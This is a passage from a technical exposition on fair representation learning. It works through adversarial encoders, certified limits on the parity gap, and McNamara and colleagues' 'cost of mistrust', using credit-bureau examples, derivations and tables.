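*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) replaced each person's data with probabilities of belonging to various clusters. Training balanced three aims: similar cluster probabilities for the two groups, similar treatment of similar people, and accurate prediction. Later methods used adversarial training, in which one neural network, the encoder, produces Z and another, the adversary, predicts the group from it. Madras and colleagues alternate between training the adversary to predict the group better from the current Z and training the encoder to change Z so that the group is harder to predict. Two more networks predict the target and reconstruct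 the original data, which keeps the encoder from deleting everything.

McNamara and colleagues use an encoder and a network that estimates the group. The encoder takes a person's data and returns data with the same columns, so that the bank can still interpret them. The second network, the evaluator, receives Z and estimates η_S^f(z). Each network has one hidden layer of 100 units, and training alternates between them. The bureau does not need the target for this. Instead, it tries to keep Z close to X, and the encoder minimizes

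average distance between X and f(X) − λ × (lowest R_S that any user of Z can achieve)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second rewards the encoder when even the best possible guesser does badly. In their 2017 version, McNamara and colleagues used the evaluator's prediction loss for this second term. A later version instead puts the evaluator's estimates into the formula for the best possible guesser's risk, which is E[min(η_S^f(Z), 1 − η_S^f(Z))] / 2 when c_S = 1/2.

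Suppose the bureau in the example records type 1 as the number 1 and type 2 as the number 2. Leaving the data unchanged has a reconstruction error of 0 and a lowest R_S of 0.20. Moving everyone to 1.5 has a reconstruction error of 0.5 and raises the lowest R_S to 0.25. The encoder should therefore merge the types only if 0.05λ is more than 0.5, which means λ must be above 10. This λ weighs the group risk against a distance, so it cannot be compared with the λ in the combined risk. If the bureau recorded the types as 10 and 20 instead, the threshold would be 100.

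### Why a failed adversary proves little

Suppose the encoder moves type 1 to 1.49 and type 2 to 1.51. An evaluator that responds only to large differences may estimate η_S^f as about 0.5 for everyone, which would make the data look clean. But a bank can subtract 1.5, multiply by 100 and recover the types perfectly, so the largest parity gap is still 0.20.

When a particular adversary fails, we learn only that the largest gap is at least as big as the one that adversary produced, but the guarantee requires an upper limit on the gap. Madras and colleagues prove that their adversary's score gives such a limit on every user's parity gap if the adversary is the best possible, and they warn that a weak adversary leads the producer to underestimate unfairness. McNamara and colleagues add that a user who wants only accurate predictions may have an incentive to test the data with a weak learner,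 since that makes the representation look fair.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that representations can still reveal race even when the adversary used in training fails to predict it. They trained an encoder on tweets to predict sentiment while an adversary tried to guess the author's race, which the dataset's creators had inferred from location and wording. Half the tweets came from each group, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. By the end of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. A new network with the same architecture, trained on the finished representations, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. When the encoder was instead trained to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, a new network recovered race with 63.1% accuracy.

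If the groups are equal in size, a user who approves everyone such a network assigns to group 1 has a parity gap of twice the network's accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 63.1% therefore implies a gap of 0.26, although the original adversary's performance suggested a gap near zero. The new network did better, with no advantage in size or design, because the encoder was fixed while it trained. The original adversary had to adapt to an encoder that was being trained against it.

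Adversarial training still removes some information. Without it, a network in the second task recovered race with 71.5% accuracy. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that the adversarial penalty made a classifier trained afterwards worse at recovering the attributes, but did not remove the information completely. According to the paper, incomplete removal is especially likely if the adversary has limited capacity or the attribute is correlated with the target.

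McNamara and colleagues' formula avoids part of this problem because it describes the best possible user instead of any particular one. But the bureau must estimate η_S^f to use it. If the evaluator wrongly returns 0.5 for everyone, the formula wrongly returns a gap of zero.

### The cost to individual fairness

Cleaning the data can also lead a bank to treat similar people differently. Suppose people in one neighbourhood tend to earn less, and the encoder raises their recorded incomes to hide where they live. Two people from different neighbourhoods who earn the same amount will then have different incomes in the cleaned data, and a bank may approve one and refuse the other.

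Dwork and colleagues call a rule individually fair if the difference between its decisions for any two people is no greater than the distance between them:

D(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d measures how different the two people are and D measures how differently the rule treats them. McNamara and colleagues ask what happens when a bank applies such a rule to cleaned data. Let δ be the share of people whom f moves by more than some distance ε. If we pick two people at random, the probability that f moves either of them by more than ε is at most 2δ. Otherwise, their cleaned versions are at most d(x, x′) + 2ε apart, and because the rule is individually fair, its decisions differ by no more than that. Therefore

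share of pairs whose decisions differ by more than d(x, x′) + 2ε ≤ 2δ

If the encoder moves 3% of people by more than ε, at most 6% of pairs can exceed the relaxed limit. The bureau can estimate δ from X and Z alone, so it can report this figure to the regulator without knowing the target or the bank's rule.

The bound is less useful when the encoder changes the data a lot, as hiding the group often requires. If δ is one half or more, the bound allows every pair to exceed the limit. Merging the two types at 1.5 moves everyone by 0.5, so any ε below 0.5 gives δ = 1. With ε = 0.5, δ falls to 0, but the relaxed limit then allows decisions to differ by at least 1, the most that two approval probabilities can differ. In both cases the bound rules out nothing, even though merging the types gives everyone the same decision and so cannot violate individual fairness. Individual fairness only requires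 treating similar people similarly, so a bank that can no longer distinguish good risks from bad ones can still satisfy it.

### Guarantees from finite samples

The limits on the parity gap and disparate impact are exact if the bureau knows η_S^f, but in practice it has only a sample. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that neither McNamara and colleagues' method nor Madras and colleagues' provides a practical certificate. Both derive a valid limit but then approximate it with a neural network, and nobody knows how far off the approximation is.

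They allow Z to take only a limited number of values. A decision tree divides people into cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same cleaned data. They choose splits that separate people by target while keeping the mix of groups in each cell as even as possible. The producer can then count how many people in each cell belong to each group. The producer uses separate parts of the data to estimate the overall group rates, the group rates within cells and the sizes of the cells, allowing for sampling error in each. This gives an upper limit on the parity gap that holds with 95% confidence for any user of the cells.

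Jovanović and colleagues tested one such certificate on a health dataset, with age as the group. A neural network trained on the cleaned data had a parity gap of 0.262, and the certified limit was 0.391. They trained 24 other classifiers on the same data, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had larger gaps than the original network, but all stayed below the limit. Certificates can be much looser. For one of five further prediction tasks, a representation with a measured gap of no more than 0.20 had a certified limit of 0.73.

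The method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the producer choose the limit and the confidence level in advance. It learns a representation from one part of the data, trains an adversary on it and then tests the adversary's gap on another part. If the test cannot show that the gap is within the limit, the method returns no representation. In experiments on three datasets with the confidence level set to 90%, it met the limit at least 90% of the time. Several earlier methods met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on new data.

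This method allows more varied representations than a fixed set of cells, and Luo and colleagues found its limits tighter. But their proof assumes the best possible adversary, which in practice they approximate by training a network. Testing on held-out data can show that an adversary has overfitted, but not whether a better one exists. When a regulator expects determined opponents, the looser certificate from counting people in cells is safer.

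### New populations and outside data

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the population it describes. Suppose the bureau merges the two types but also tells the bank whether each person has a savings account. Half of each group has one, so account ownership is unrelated to group and the largest parity gap is 0. At one branch, however, 70% of applicants from group 1 and 40% of applicants from group 0 have an account, so approving only account holders there produces a gap of 0.30.

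Lechner and colleagues prove that no useful representation avoids this problem. For any rule that does not treat everyone alike, they construct a population in which the rule approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other, so the gap is as large as possible. Real populations are rarely so extreme, but applicants differ between branches, lenders and years. A bureau that wants its guarantee to hold for a particular bank should calculate it from that bank's applicants, and recalculate it when they change.

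Outside data are a more serious problem. The derivation of the largest gap assumed that the user knows nothing about a person except Z. If the bank also has other information W, the bureau needs to apply the formula to Z and W together, and the largest gap stays the same or rises.

It can rise from 0 to 1 even if W is harmless by itself. Suppose half of each group has a savings account, half has a phone contract, and the bank knows who has which. Everyone in group 1 has either both or neither, while everyone in group 0 has exactly one. The bank can't infer anything about a person's group from either fact alone, but it can identify the group with certainty from both. Lechner and colleagues use a pair of features like this to show that nobody can judge the fairness of a feature without knowing which other features the decision-maker has.

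A bank usually knows its applicants' names and addresses, and it may have years of their transactions. The bureau can account for this information only if it knows what the bank holds, and it cannot remove anything from the bank's own records. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the regulator can stop the bank from using other data in its decisions.

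## An exact formula for the cost of mistrust

Suppose a bank that wants to be fair minimizes Menon and Williamson's combined risk, R_YS = R_Y − λR_S. With the original data, it would use the best possible rule, h*. With cleaned data, it can only use a rule that depends on Z, and the best of these is g*. McNamara and colleagues define the cost of mistrust as the difference between the two combined risks:

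cost of mistrust = R_YS(g*∘f) − R_YS(h*)

Here g*∘f means applying f to a person's data and then g* to the result, and λ is the same in both terms. This quantity first appeared in 2017, with bounds for particular cases, and the same researchers published an exact formula in 2019.

The cost of mistrust is never negative. A bank that holds X could compute Z itself and then apply g*, so having the original data can't make its best rule worse.

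The definition assumes that the bank knows η_S^f, the probability of belonging to group 1 for each value of Z, which it needs to find g*. McNamara and colleagues point out that a bank without group labels cannot estimate η_S^f. If the bureau in the example population passes on the types unchanged, the cost of mistrust is zero for every λ. At λ = 3.5, however, the best rule is to approve everyone, and a bank that doesn't know which type is more common in group 1 has no reason to do so. If it approves only type 1, its combined risk is −0.625 instead of −0.650. The bureau could prevent this extra loss by publishing η_S^f. This would not weaken its guarantee on the parity gap, which already assumes an adversary who knows η_S^f.

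### Deriving the formula

The formula for R_Y in terms of a rule's approvals has an exact counterpart for the group:

R_S(h) = (1 − c_S)π_S + E[(c_S − η_S(X)) h(X)]

Subtracting λ times this from R_Y gives

R_YS(h) = K − E[G(X) h(X)]

where K = (1 − c_Y)π_Y − λ(1 − c_S)π_S is the combined risk of refusing everyone, and

G(x) = (η_Y(x) − c_Y) − λ(η_S(x) − c_S)

G(x) is the net benefit of approving a person with input x, meaning the amount by which the approval lowers the combined risk. The best rule on the original data approves whenever G(x) is at least zero, so it collects every positive benefit and avoids every negative one:

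R_YS(h*) = K − E[max(G(X), 0)]

A bank with cleaned data must treat everyone with the same z alike. The benefit of approving them is the average of G over those people. Because η_Y^f(z) and η_S^f(z) are themselves averages of η_Y(x) and η_S(x) over the people whom f maps to z, this average is

G^f(z) = (η_Y^f(z) − c_Y) − λ(η_S^f(z) − c_S)

The bank approves everyone at z if G^f(z) is at least zero. K depends only on the overall rates, which cleaning does not change, so it cancels when we subtract one combined risk from the other:

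cost of mistrust = E[max(G(X), 0)] − E[max(G^f(Z), 0)]

McNamara and colleagues write the result with minimums instead. For any two numbers a and b, max(a − b, 0) = a − min(a, b). If a is η_Y − c_Y and b is λ(η_S − c_S), then a − b is G. The average of a is π_Y − c_Y for both the original and the cleaned data, so it cancels too, leaving

cost of mistrust = E[min(η_Y^f(Z) − c_Y, λ(η_S^f(Z) − c_S))] − E[min(η_Y(X) − c_Y, λ(η_S(X) − c_S))]

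The formula holds for any population, representation function, pair of weights and λ, including a negative λ. Z need not resemble X, and the probabilities need not change smoothly with the data. But calculating it requires η_Y, so a credit bureau without repayment records has to rely on an upper bound.

### Merging people who need different decisions

The formula is easier to interpret one value of Z at a time. Among people with value z, let P(z) be the average of max(G, 0) and N(z) the average of max(−G, 0). These are the means of the positive and negative parts of the net benefit, so G^f(z) = P(z) − N(z).

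If P(z) is larger, the bank approves everyone at z. Compared with a bank that could tell these people apart, it loses N(z), because it approves some people it would have refused. If N(z) is larger, it refuses everyone and loses P(z). In both cases it loses the smaller of the two, so

cost of mistrust = E[min(P(Z), N(Z))]

Suppose 100 people share a value of Z. Approving each of 90 of them has a net benefit of 0.02, and approving each of the other ten has a net benefit of −0.30. Then P is 0.018 and N is 0.030. The bank refuses all 100 because the large losses from approving the ten outweigh the small gains from approving the 90. With the original data, it would have approved the 90, so it loses an average of 0.018 per person.

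Neither P nor N can be negative, so the cost of mistrust can't be either. It is zero exactly when no value of Z combines people with positive G and people with negative G. A representation can therefore discard a lot of information while the cost of mistrust stays zero, as long as it merges only people who share an optimal decision. Either decision is optimal for people with G = 0, so the bureau can merge them with anyone.

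Further merging never lowers the cost. When the bureau combines two values of Z, it adds their positive parts together and their negative parts together, and the smaller of these two totals is at least the sum of the smaller part from each value. The cost is therefore highest when everyone gets the same value of Z, and it then equals the smaller of E[max(G(X), 0)] and E[max(−G(X), 0)]. Someone who knows the population can calculate this maximum before anyone designs a representation.

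### The cost in the example population

With both weights at 1/2, the net benefit of approval in the example population is 0.4 − 0.1λ for type 1 and −0.3 + 0.1λ for type 2. At λ = 1, these are 0.3 and −0.2. Each type makes up half the population, so if the bureau merges them, P is 0.15 and N is 0.10. The bank then approves everyone, and the cost of mistrust is 0.10.

McNamara and colleagues' version gives the same answer. For the merged data, the minimum of 0.55 − 0.5 and 0 is 0. For the original data, the minimum is 0.1 for type 1 and −0.3 for type 2, which averages −0.1, so the difference is 0.10.

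To see what this cost consists of, we can separate the two risks:

cost of mistrust = [R_Y(g*∘f) − R_Y(h*)] − λ[R_S(g*∘f) − R_S(h*)]

The first bracket is the accuracy difference and the second is the fairness difference. At λ = 1, merging the types leads the bank to approve everyone instead of only type 1. R_Y rises from 0.075 to 0.225, an accuracy loss of 0.15, or 30 percentage points of ordinary error. R_S rises from 0.20 to 0.25, a fairness gain of 0.05. The cost is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10.

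In terms of error rates, λ = 1 means the bank would accept up to half a point of error to narrow the gap by one point. Merging the types narrows the gap by 20 points, which the bank values at 10 points of error, but it adds 30 points of error. The net loss is 20 points of error, or 0.10 in combined risk.

The rule that a trusted bank would have used changes with λ. The bank with merged data approves everyone at every λ, because it can't affect the gap and 55% of people repay.

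| λ | Best rule with original data | Change in R_Y after merging | Change in R_S after merging | Cost of mistrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approve type 1 only | +0.15 | +0.05 | 0.15 |
| 1 | Approve type 1 only | +0.15 | +0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Approve type 1 only | +0.15 | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3.5 | Approve everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Approve type 2 only | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The cost of mistrust is 0.15 − 0.05λ for λ up to 3. It is highest for an indifferent bank, which gets no benefit from the smaller gap. For λ between 3 and 4, the cost is zero because a trusted bank would have approved everyone anyway, so a user who wanted parity loses nothing when the bureau imposes it.

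When λ is above 4, the cost is 0.05λ − 0.20, even though merging the types now makes the bank more accurate. At λ = 5, merging reduces its error rate from 0.85 to 0.45. The cost is still positive because the bank can no longer produce the gap in favour of group 0 that lowers the combined risk. McNamara and colleagues note that the accuracy and fairness differences can each be positive or negative, and at λ = 5 both are negative.

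A zero cost of mistrust also doesn't guarantee that the bank is as accurate as a trusted bank would be. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of 0.10. A trusted bank would approve all of type 1 and half of type 2, with an error rate of 0.30. A bank with merged data has an error rate of 0.45 and a gap of zero, so it loses 15 percentage points of accuracy and is fairer than the regulator requires. Yet the cost of mistrust is zero at λ = 3, the value that corresponds to this limit, because the gain in fairness exactly offsets the loss of accuracy in the combined risk.

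A less drastic option than merging everyone is for the bureau to report the wrong type for some applicants at random. McNamara and colleagues leave random representations for future work, but the derivation still applies, because the random choice adds no information about a person's repayment or group. At λ = 1, reporting the wrong type for 20% of applicants has a cost of 0.05 and reduces the largest possible gap to 0.12. At 40%, the cost reaches 0.10, the same as merging the types completely, but an adversary could still produce a gap of 0.04. The report is then of no value to the bank, which does just as well by approving everyone. The bureau could therefore go on to 50%, which removes the remaining gap without raising the cost.

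### When the whole cost is in the fairness term

McNamara and colleagues give two examples, both with λ = 1 and both weights equal to 1/2. As in the example population, there are two equally common types, group 1 makes up 60% of type 1 and 40% of type 2, and the cleaning merges the types. Only the target probabilities differ, so we can think of the three cases as three organizations that receive the same cleaned data and predict different things.

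| | First example | Second example | Example population |
|---|---|---|---|
| η_Y for types 1 and 2 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.2 |
| G for types 1 and 2 | 0.1, 0.5 | −0.3, 0.1 | 0.3, −0.2 |
| Best rule with original data | Approve everyone | Approve type 2 only | Approve type 1 only |
| Best rule with merged data | Approve everyone | Refuse everyone | Approve everyone |
| Change in R_Y | 0 | 0 | +0.15 |
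| Change in R_S | 0 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Cost of mistrust | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In the first example, approval has a positive net benefit for both types, so merging them changes no decisions and costs nothing.

In the second, the trusted user approves type 2 and refuses type 1. It is wrong about 50% of type 2 and 30% of type 1, so its error rate is 0.40. With merged data, 40% of people have Y = 1, so the user refuses everyone, and its error rate is still 0.40. R_Y is 0.20 in both cases, so the whole cost of 0.05 comes from R_S, which falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

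Fairness, as measured by the parity gap, improves even though R_S falls. The trusted user approves 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, a gap of −0.20. The user with merged data refuses everyone, so its gap is zero. Cleaning the data removes a disparity without adding any error, yet this counts as a cost in the formula because the combined risk treats a negative gap as better than a zero gap.

The cost disappears if the regulator limits the gap in both directions. A trusted user could then refuse everyone, which has the lowest possible error rate and no gap, and a user with merged data would do the same. A positive cost of mistrust may therefore represent lost accuracy, a lost opportunity to favour group 0, or some of each. One should look at the two differences separately, and at the sign of the gap, before treating it as a loss that somebody bears for fairness.

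The second example also shows why the condition for a zero cost needs its exception for ties. McNamara and colleagues write that the cost is positive whenever the optimal rule treats merged people differently. In this example, at λ = 0, G is −0.2 for type 1 and 0 for type 2. Their rule approves people with G = 0, so it approves type 2 and refuses type 1. The cost of merging the types is still zero, because refusing type 2 is just as good as approving it.

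A positive cost doesn't mean that the bureau chose badly, either. If it knows the target, McNamara and colleagues have it minimize

(lowest R_Y that any user of Z can achieve) − λ × (lowest R_S that any user of Z can achieve)

The first term protects an indifferent user's accuracy, and the second protects people from an adversary. In the second example, the objective is −0.05 if the bureau merges the types and 0 if it doesn't, so merging is the right choice despite the cost of mistrust, which falls on a fairness-driven user whom the objective doesn't include. In the example population at λ = 1, the objective is −0.025 with merging and −0.125 without, so a bureau that knew the repayment rates would keep the types separate. It would merge them only if λ were above 3.

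### Measuring the loss in accuracy alone

In *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, Agarwal and Deshpande (2022) define the cost of fair representation in terms of accuracy alone. It is the error rate of the best classifier on cleaned data minus the error rate of the best fair classifier on the original data. They require every classifier on the cleaned data to satisfy demographic parity exactly, so neither error rate depends on λ. They point out that McNamara and colleagues' results concern a different objective and do not imply a bound on this cost.

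They also prove that a bureau can always reduce it to zero if it can use each person's group and make some choices at random. The bureau ranks the people in each group by their probability of having Y = 1, then cuts both rankings into bands at the same percentiles. Each band contains the same share of both groups, so a person's band gives no information about their group.

In the example population, the top 40% of each group is all type 1 and the bottom 40% is all type 2. The middle 20% is type 1 in group 1 and type 2 in group 0. The bureau tells the bank only which of these three bands a person is in.

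| Band | From group 1 | From group 0 | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 200 of type 1 | 200 of type 1 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 100 of type 1 | 100 of type 2 | 0.55 |
| Bottom | 200 of type 2 | 200 of type 2 | 0.20 |

The bank approves the top two bands. Its error rate is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.21, the lowest possible under exact parity even for a lender who knows everyone's type and group. Merging the types gives an error rate of 0.45, so its cost by Agarwal and Deshpande's measure is 0.24. Yet the cost of mistrust from merging is zero for λ between 3 and 4, mainly because McNamara and colleagues use a different baseline. Their trusted bank sees only the type, and without group membership it can't achieve parity with an error rate below 0.45.

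If we compare the three bands with that same group-blind bank at λ = 3.5, the combined risk is −0.770 with the bands and −0.650 with the original data, so the apparent cost of mistrust is −0.12. The proof that the cost is never negative doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the bank could compute Z from X, and the bureau used group labels that the bank does not have.

Giving the trusted bank the group labels restores the guarantee, but the cost of mistrust is then positive even though the three bands lead to far more accurate decisions than the trusted bank would make. At λ = 1, the best group-aware rule approves everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1. Its error rate is 0.57, its gap is −1 and its combined risk is −0.215. With the bands, the combined risk is −0.145, so the cost of mistrust is 0.07. The bands have no cost by Agarwal and Deshpande's measure, and they have one here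 only because they prevent the bank from excluding an entire group.

Agarwal and Deshpande's construction has practical drawbacks. The bureau needs the target to rank people, so the bands suit only one purpose. It must also use each applicant's group, which the law may forbid. Finally, it must randomly choose 100 of the 300 type 1 people in group 1 for the middle band. Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge that random decisions can give the same person different results on different occasions.

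### Several users of the same data

Because the cost of mistrust depends on the target, data that one organization can use without losing accuracy may cause a large loss of accuracy for another. Maio and Chaintreau (2020), in *Incentives Needed for Low-Cost Fair Lateral Data Reuse*, study this problem with a publisher that releases one dataset to many firms. They distinguish the cost of fairness, which arises from differences between the groups, from what they call the cost of demographic secrecy. The cost of demographic secrecy arises because the publisher has to make different people's data identical to hide their groups, so every firm must treat those people alike.

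An example with four people is enough to show the difference. Suppose a bank wants to know who will repay a loan and an insurer wants to know who will make a claim.

| Person | Group | Repays | Makes a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | No |
| B | 1 | No | Yes |
| C | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0 | No | No |

Each group contains one person who repays and one who makes a claim. Both firms could predict perfectly and satisfy demographic parity, so the cost of fairness is zero. But to hide the groups, the publisher has to merge each person in group 1 with someone in group 0. Merging A with C and B with D is ideal for the bank, but the insurer then gets two of the four people wrong. Merging A with D and B with C suits the insurer, but the bank then gets two wrong.

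With only one firm, the publisher can match people on that firm's target, and Maio and Chaintreau find that the two costs are equal. Each additional firm adds another outcome on which people have to match. In their model, where the firms' prediction tasks are independent, the cost of fairness grows linearly with the number of firms, while the added cost of secrecy grows exponentially. This weakens one of the main arguments for fair representations, that a bureau can clean the data once and let everybody use it.

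Their alternative is to release data from which the most profitable decisions are also fair. The publisher could release everything about the four people above, because each firm's most accurate rule already satisfies parity. This works only if firms care about profit alone. A firm willing to lose money to discriminate could use the same data to reject everyone in group 1. Hiding the groups would prevent that.

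## Estimating and reducing the cost of mistrust

A credit bureau without repayment records can't calculate the exact cost of mistrust, but it can always measure how far its cleaning moves people's data. If people with similar data are about equally likely to repay, and about equally likely to belong to group 1, small moves should do little harm. McNamara and colleagues made this precise with an upper bound:

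cost of mistrust ≤ (l_Y + λl_S) × E‖X − f(X)‖

The last factor is the reconstruction error. The constants l_Y and l_S limit how quickly the two probabilities can change with the data. For any two points x and x′,

|η_Y(x) − η_Y(x′)| ≤ l_Y‖x − x′‖ and |η_S(x) − η_S(x′)| ≤ l_S‖x − x′‖

For example, if l_Y is 0.7, the repayment probabilities at two points one unit apart differ by at most 0.7. These are Lipschitz conditions.

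### Why the bound holds

The bank's best rule for the cleaned data, g*, is at least as good as any other rule it could apply to them. We can therefore limit the cost by looking at a worse rule. Suppose the bank ignores the cleaning and applies h*, the best rule for the original data, to f(X). The combined risk of any rule h is K − E[G(X)h(X)], where G(x) is the net benefit of approving a person with input x, so

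cost of mistrust ≤ E[G(X)(h*(X) − h*(f(X)))]

Only people who get different decisions at x and f(x) contribute to this average, and each of them contributes |G(x)|.

The rule h* approves where G is at least zero and refuses where it is negative. If its decisions at x and f(x) differ, the straight line between the two points must cross the decision boundary, at some point x′ where G is zero. That point is no further from x than f(x) is. Since G(x) = (η_Y(x) − c_Y) − λ(η_S(x) − c_S), it changes by at most l_Y + λl_S per unit of distance. Therefore

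|G(x)| ≤ (l_Y + λl_S)‖x − x′‖ ≤ (l_Y + λl_S)‖x − f(x)‖

Averaging over the population gives the bound. If a short move reverses someone's decision, that person was already close to the boundary, where a wrong decision loses little.

This proof relies on points between x and f(x), which don't exist in a population with only two types. The limit still holds, because when G(x) and G(f(x)) have opposite signs, they differ by at least |G(x)|.

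### The bound in the example population

Type 1 is at x = 1 and type 2 is at x = 2. Their repayment probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, so l_Y is 0.7, and their probabilities of belonging to group 1 are 0.6 and 0.4, so l_S is 0.2. If the bureau maps both types to 2, half the population moves by one unit, so the reconstruction error is 0.5. At λ = 1, with both weights at 1/2, the bound is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while the true cost is 0.10.

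Each step of the proof adds some of the difference.

| Quantity at λ = 1 | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact cost of mistrust | 0.10 |
| Cost if the bank applies h* to the cleaned data | 0.15 |
| After replacing \|G(x)\| with the full change in G from x to f(x) | 0.25 |
| After limiting the changes in η_Y and η_S separately | 0.45 |

A bank that applied h* to the cleaned data would refuse everyone, since everyone now looks like type 2, even though approving everyone is better. The next step replaces type 1's net benefit of 0.3 with the whole change from 0.3 to −0.2. η_Y and η_S both decrease from type 1 to type 2, so their effects on G partly cancel and G changes by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The last step of the bound adds the two effects instead, which gives 0.9.

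A bureau that knows nothing about repayment can find a tighter upper bound on the cost of mistrust than 0.45. The cost is at most half the average of |G|, and when both weights are 1/2, |G| is at most 1/2 + λ|η_S − 1/2|. In the example, this limits the cost at λ = 1 to 0.30, whatever the repayment probabilities are. The smoothness bound improves on that limit only if the reconstruction error is below one-third. McNamara and colleagues also give a range for the cost that does not assume smoothness, from zero to the combined risk of refusing everyone minus that of h*. The top of this range is 0.15 in the example, but calculating it requires η_Y.

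A large reconstruction error doesn't show that a representation is bad. If the bureau swaps the labels, so that type 1 becomes 2 and type 2 becomes 1, the bank can still distinguish the two types perfectly, so the cost is zero. But everyone has moved by one unit, so the bound is 0.9.

### Conditions for using it

The bound requires Z to lie in the same space as X, because otherwise the distance between a person's original and cleaned data is undefined. This excludes a representation that gives the bank only a cluster number or a band. The bureau can often make the bound apply by replacing each label with a typical data point from the people who share it. The cost of mistrust depends only on which people the bureau merges, so relabelling doesn't change it.

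The probabilities must also change smoothly. In Menon and Williamson's example, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and everyone above 0 has Y = 1, so η_Y jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose the bureau moves everyone within 0.01 of zero to exactly zero. This affects 1% of people and the reconstruction error is 0.00005, but at λ = 0 the cost of mistrust is 0.0025, 50 times as large. The ratio grows without limit as the window narrows, so no value of l_Y is high enough.

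In a finite population some value of l_Y always works, but it is set by the pair of people whose repayment probabilities differ most relative to the distance between them. Two applicants may have almost identical records except that one went bankrupt last year. If the distance between them is small and their repayment probabilities are far apart, l_Y is large and the bound is loose for everybody. The 2017 version of the theorem allows any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, so the bureau could give more weight to a column such as bankruptcy.

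A third problem is the sign of λ. The 2017 version requires λ to be zero or positive, but the 2019 version allows negative values without changing the bound. A regulator needs a negative λ when the unconstrained rule favours group 0. If we swap the group labels in the example, λ = −5 describes the same situation as λ = 5 did before, and merging the types still has a cost of 0.05. The printed formula gives a bound of (0.7 − 1.0) × 0.5 = −0.15, which can't be right because the cost is never negative. Replacing λ with |λ| corrects the formula and gives a bound of 0.85.

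The hardest condition to meet in practice is knowing l_Y, which describes how repayment varies with the original data. In McNamara and colleagues' arrangement, the bureau has the original data and the bank has the repayment records, so neither can estimate l_Y alone. They wrote in 2019 that the result lets a producer bound the cost using only X and Z. Those are enough to calculate the reconstruction error, and the bureau can estimate l_S from its group labels, but the bound also requires l_Y. The reconstruction error by itself is hard to interpret because it depends on the units of the data.

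In 2017, McNamara and colleagues proved a related result that restricts the bank's rule instead of using l_Y. The rule must be individually fair, meaning that any two applicants' approval probabilities differ by no more than the distance between the applicants. Applying such a rule to cleaned data increases the average difference between approval and repayment probabilities by at most the reconstruction error. If the bank in the example approved each type with its repayment probability, 0.9 for type 1 and 0.2 for type 2, the average difference would be zero. After the bureau maps everyone to 2, type 1 applicants are also approved with probability 0.2, so the average difference rises to 0.35, within the limit of 0.5. The result doesn't apply to h* because its sharp cut-off means it isn't individually fair.

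### Training without the target

The bound also helps to explain why a bureau can train its encoder without repayment records. The encoder's objective, the reconstruction error minus λ times the lowest R_S that any user of Z can achieve, doesn't include Y, so it isn't obvious why a low value should help a bank predict repayment. Setting λ to zero in the upper bound gives a limit on what an indifferent bank loses:

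lowest R_Y from Z ≤ lowest R_Y from X + l_Y × E‖X − f(X)‖

Now subtract l_Yλ × (lowest R_S from Z) from both sides:

lowest R_Y from Z − l_Yλ × (lowest R_S from Z) ≤ lowest R_Y from X + l_Y × [E‖X − f(X)‖ − λ × (lowest R_S from Z)]

A bureau that knew the target would want to minimize the left side, in which the fairness weight is l_Yλ. On the right side, the cleaning affects only the expression in square brackets, which is the encoder's objective. The encoder therefore minimizes an upper bound on the left side. McNamara and colleagues published this justification in 2019. Earlier researchers had mostly chosen their objectives by trial and error.

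Minimizing an upper bound can still lead to the wrong choice. In the example, the encoder merges the types only if λ is above 10, which corresponds to a fairness weight of 7. A bureau that knew the repayment probabilities would merge them at any weight above 3. For weights between 3 and 7, the encoder keeps the types separate when it should merge them, because the upper bound on the increase in R_Y is 0.35 and the actual increase is 0.15.

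This makes the method err toward leaving the data unchanged. Whenever a cleaned version scores better than the original data on the encoder's objective, a bureau that knew the target and used the weight l_Yλ would also prefer the cleaned version. The method is less reliable at choosing between two cleaned versions. Suppose the data record age in years and missed payments as 0 or 1. Changing someone's age by two years then counts twice as much as reversing their payment record. If both columns reveal the group equally well, the encoder will tend to distort the payment record, which is probably the column the bank needs.

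The bureau doesn't know what fairness weight it has chosen either, because the weight depends on l_Y. With λ = 12, the weight is 8.4 for repayment in the example, but only 1.2 for a target with l_Y = 0.1.

### Making some choices at random

A bureau that knows the target can reduce the loss much further by using the three bands that Agarwal and Deshpande construct from group labels and random choices, though the labels alone would not help.

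For example, a group-aware lender that never decides at random can approve or refuse each combination of type and group. The two groups' approval rates are equal only if it approves everyone, refuses everyone, or approves type 1 in one group and type 2 in the other. These rules have error rates from 0.45 to 0.55, so the lender does no better than a group-blind one. Random choices reduce its lowest error from 0.45 to 0.21. In a similar example by Agarwal and Deshpande, they reduce the lowest error from 1/2 to 3/8. The advantage is probably smaller in realistic data. Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the best rule needs random choices for at most one type of person in each group, which is a small share of people when there are thousands of types.

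Their proof that the bands lose no accuracy starts from the best fair rule, which approves the same top share r of each group. Its error rate is a convex function of r made up of straight segments, so the minimum occurs where two segments meet or at an end. Segments meet where one group's ranking passes from one type to the next. In the example, the ends and meeting points are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, with error rates of 0.55, 0.23, 0.21 and 0.45. The bureau cuts the bands at these shares, so the bank can follow the best rule by approving whole bands.

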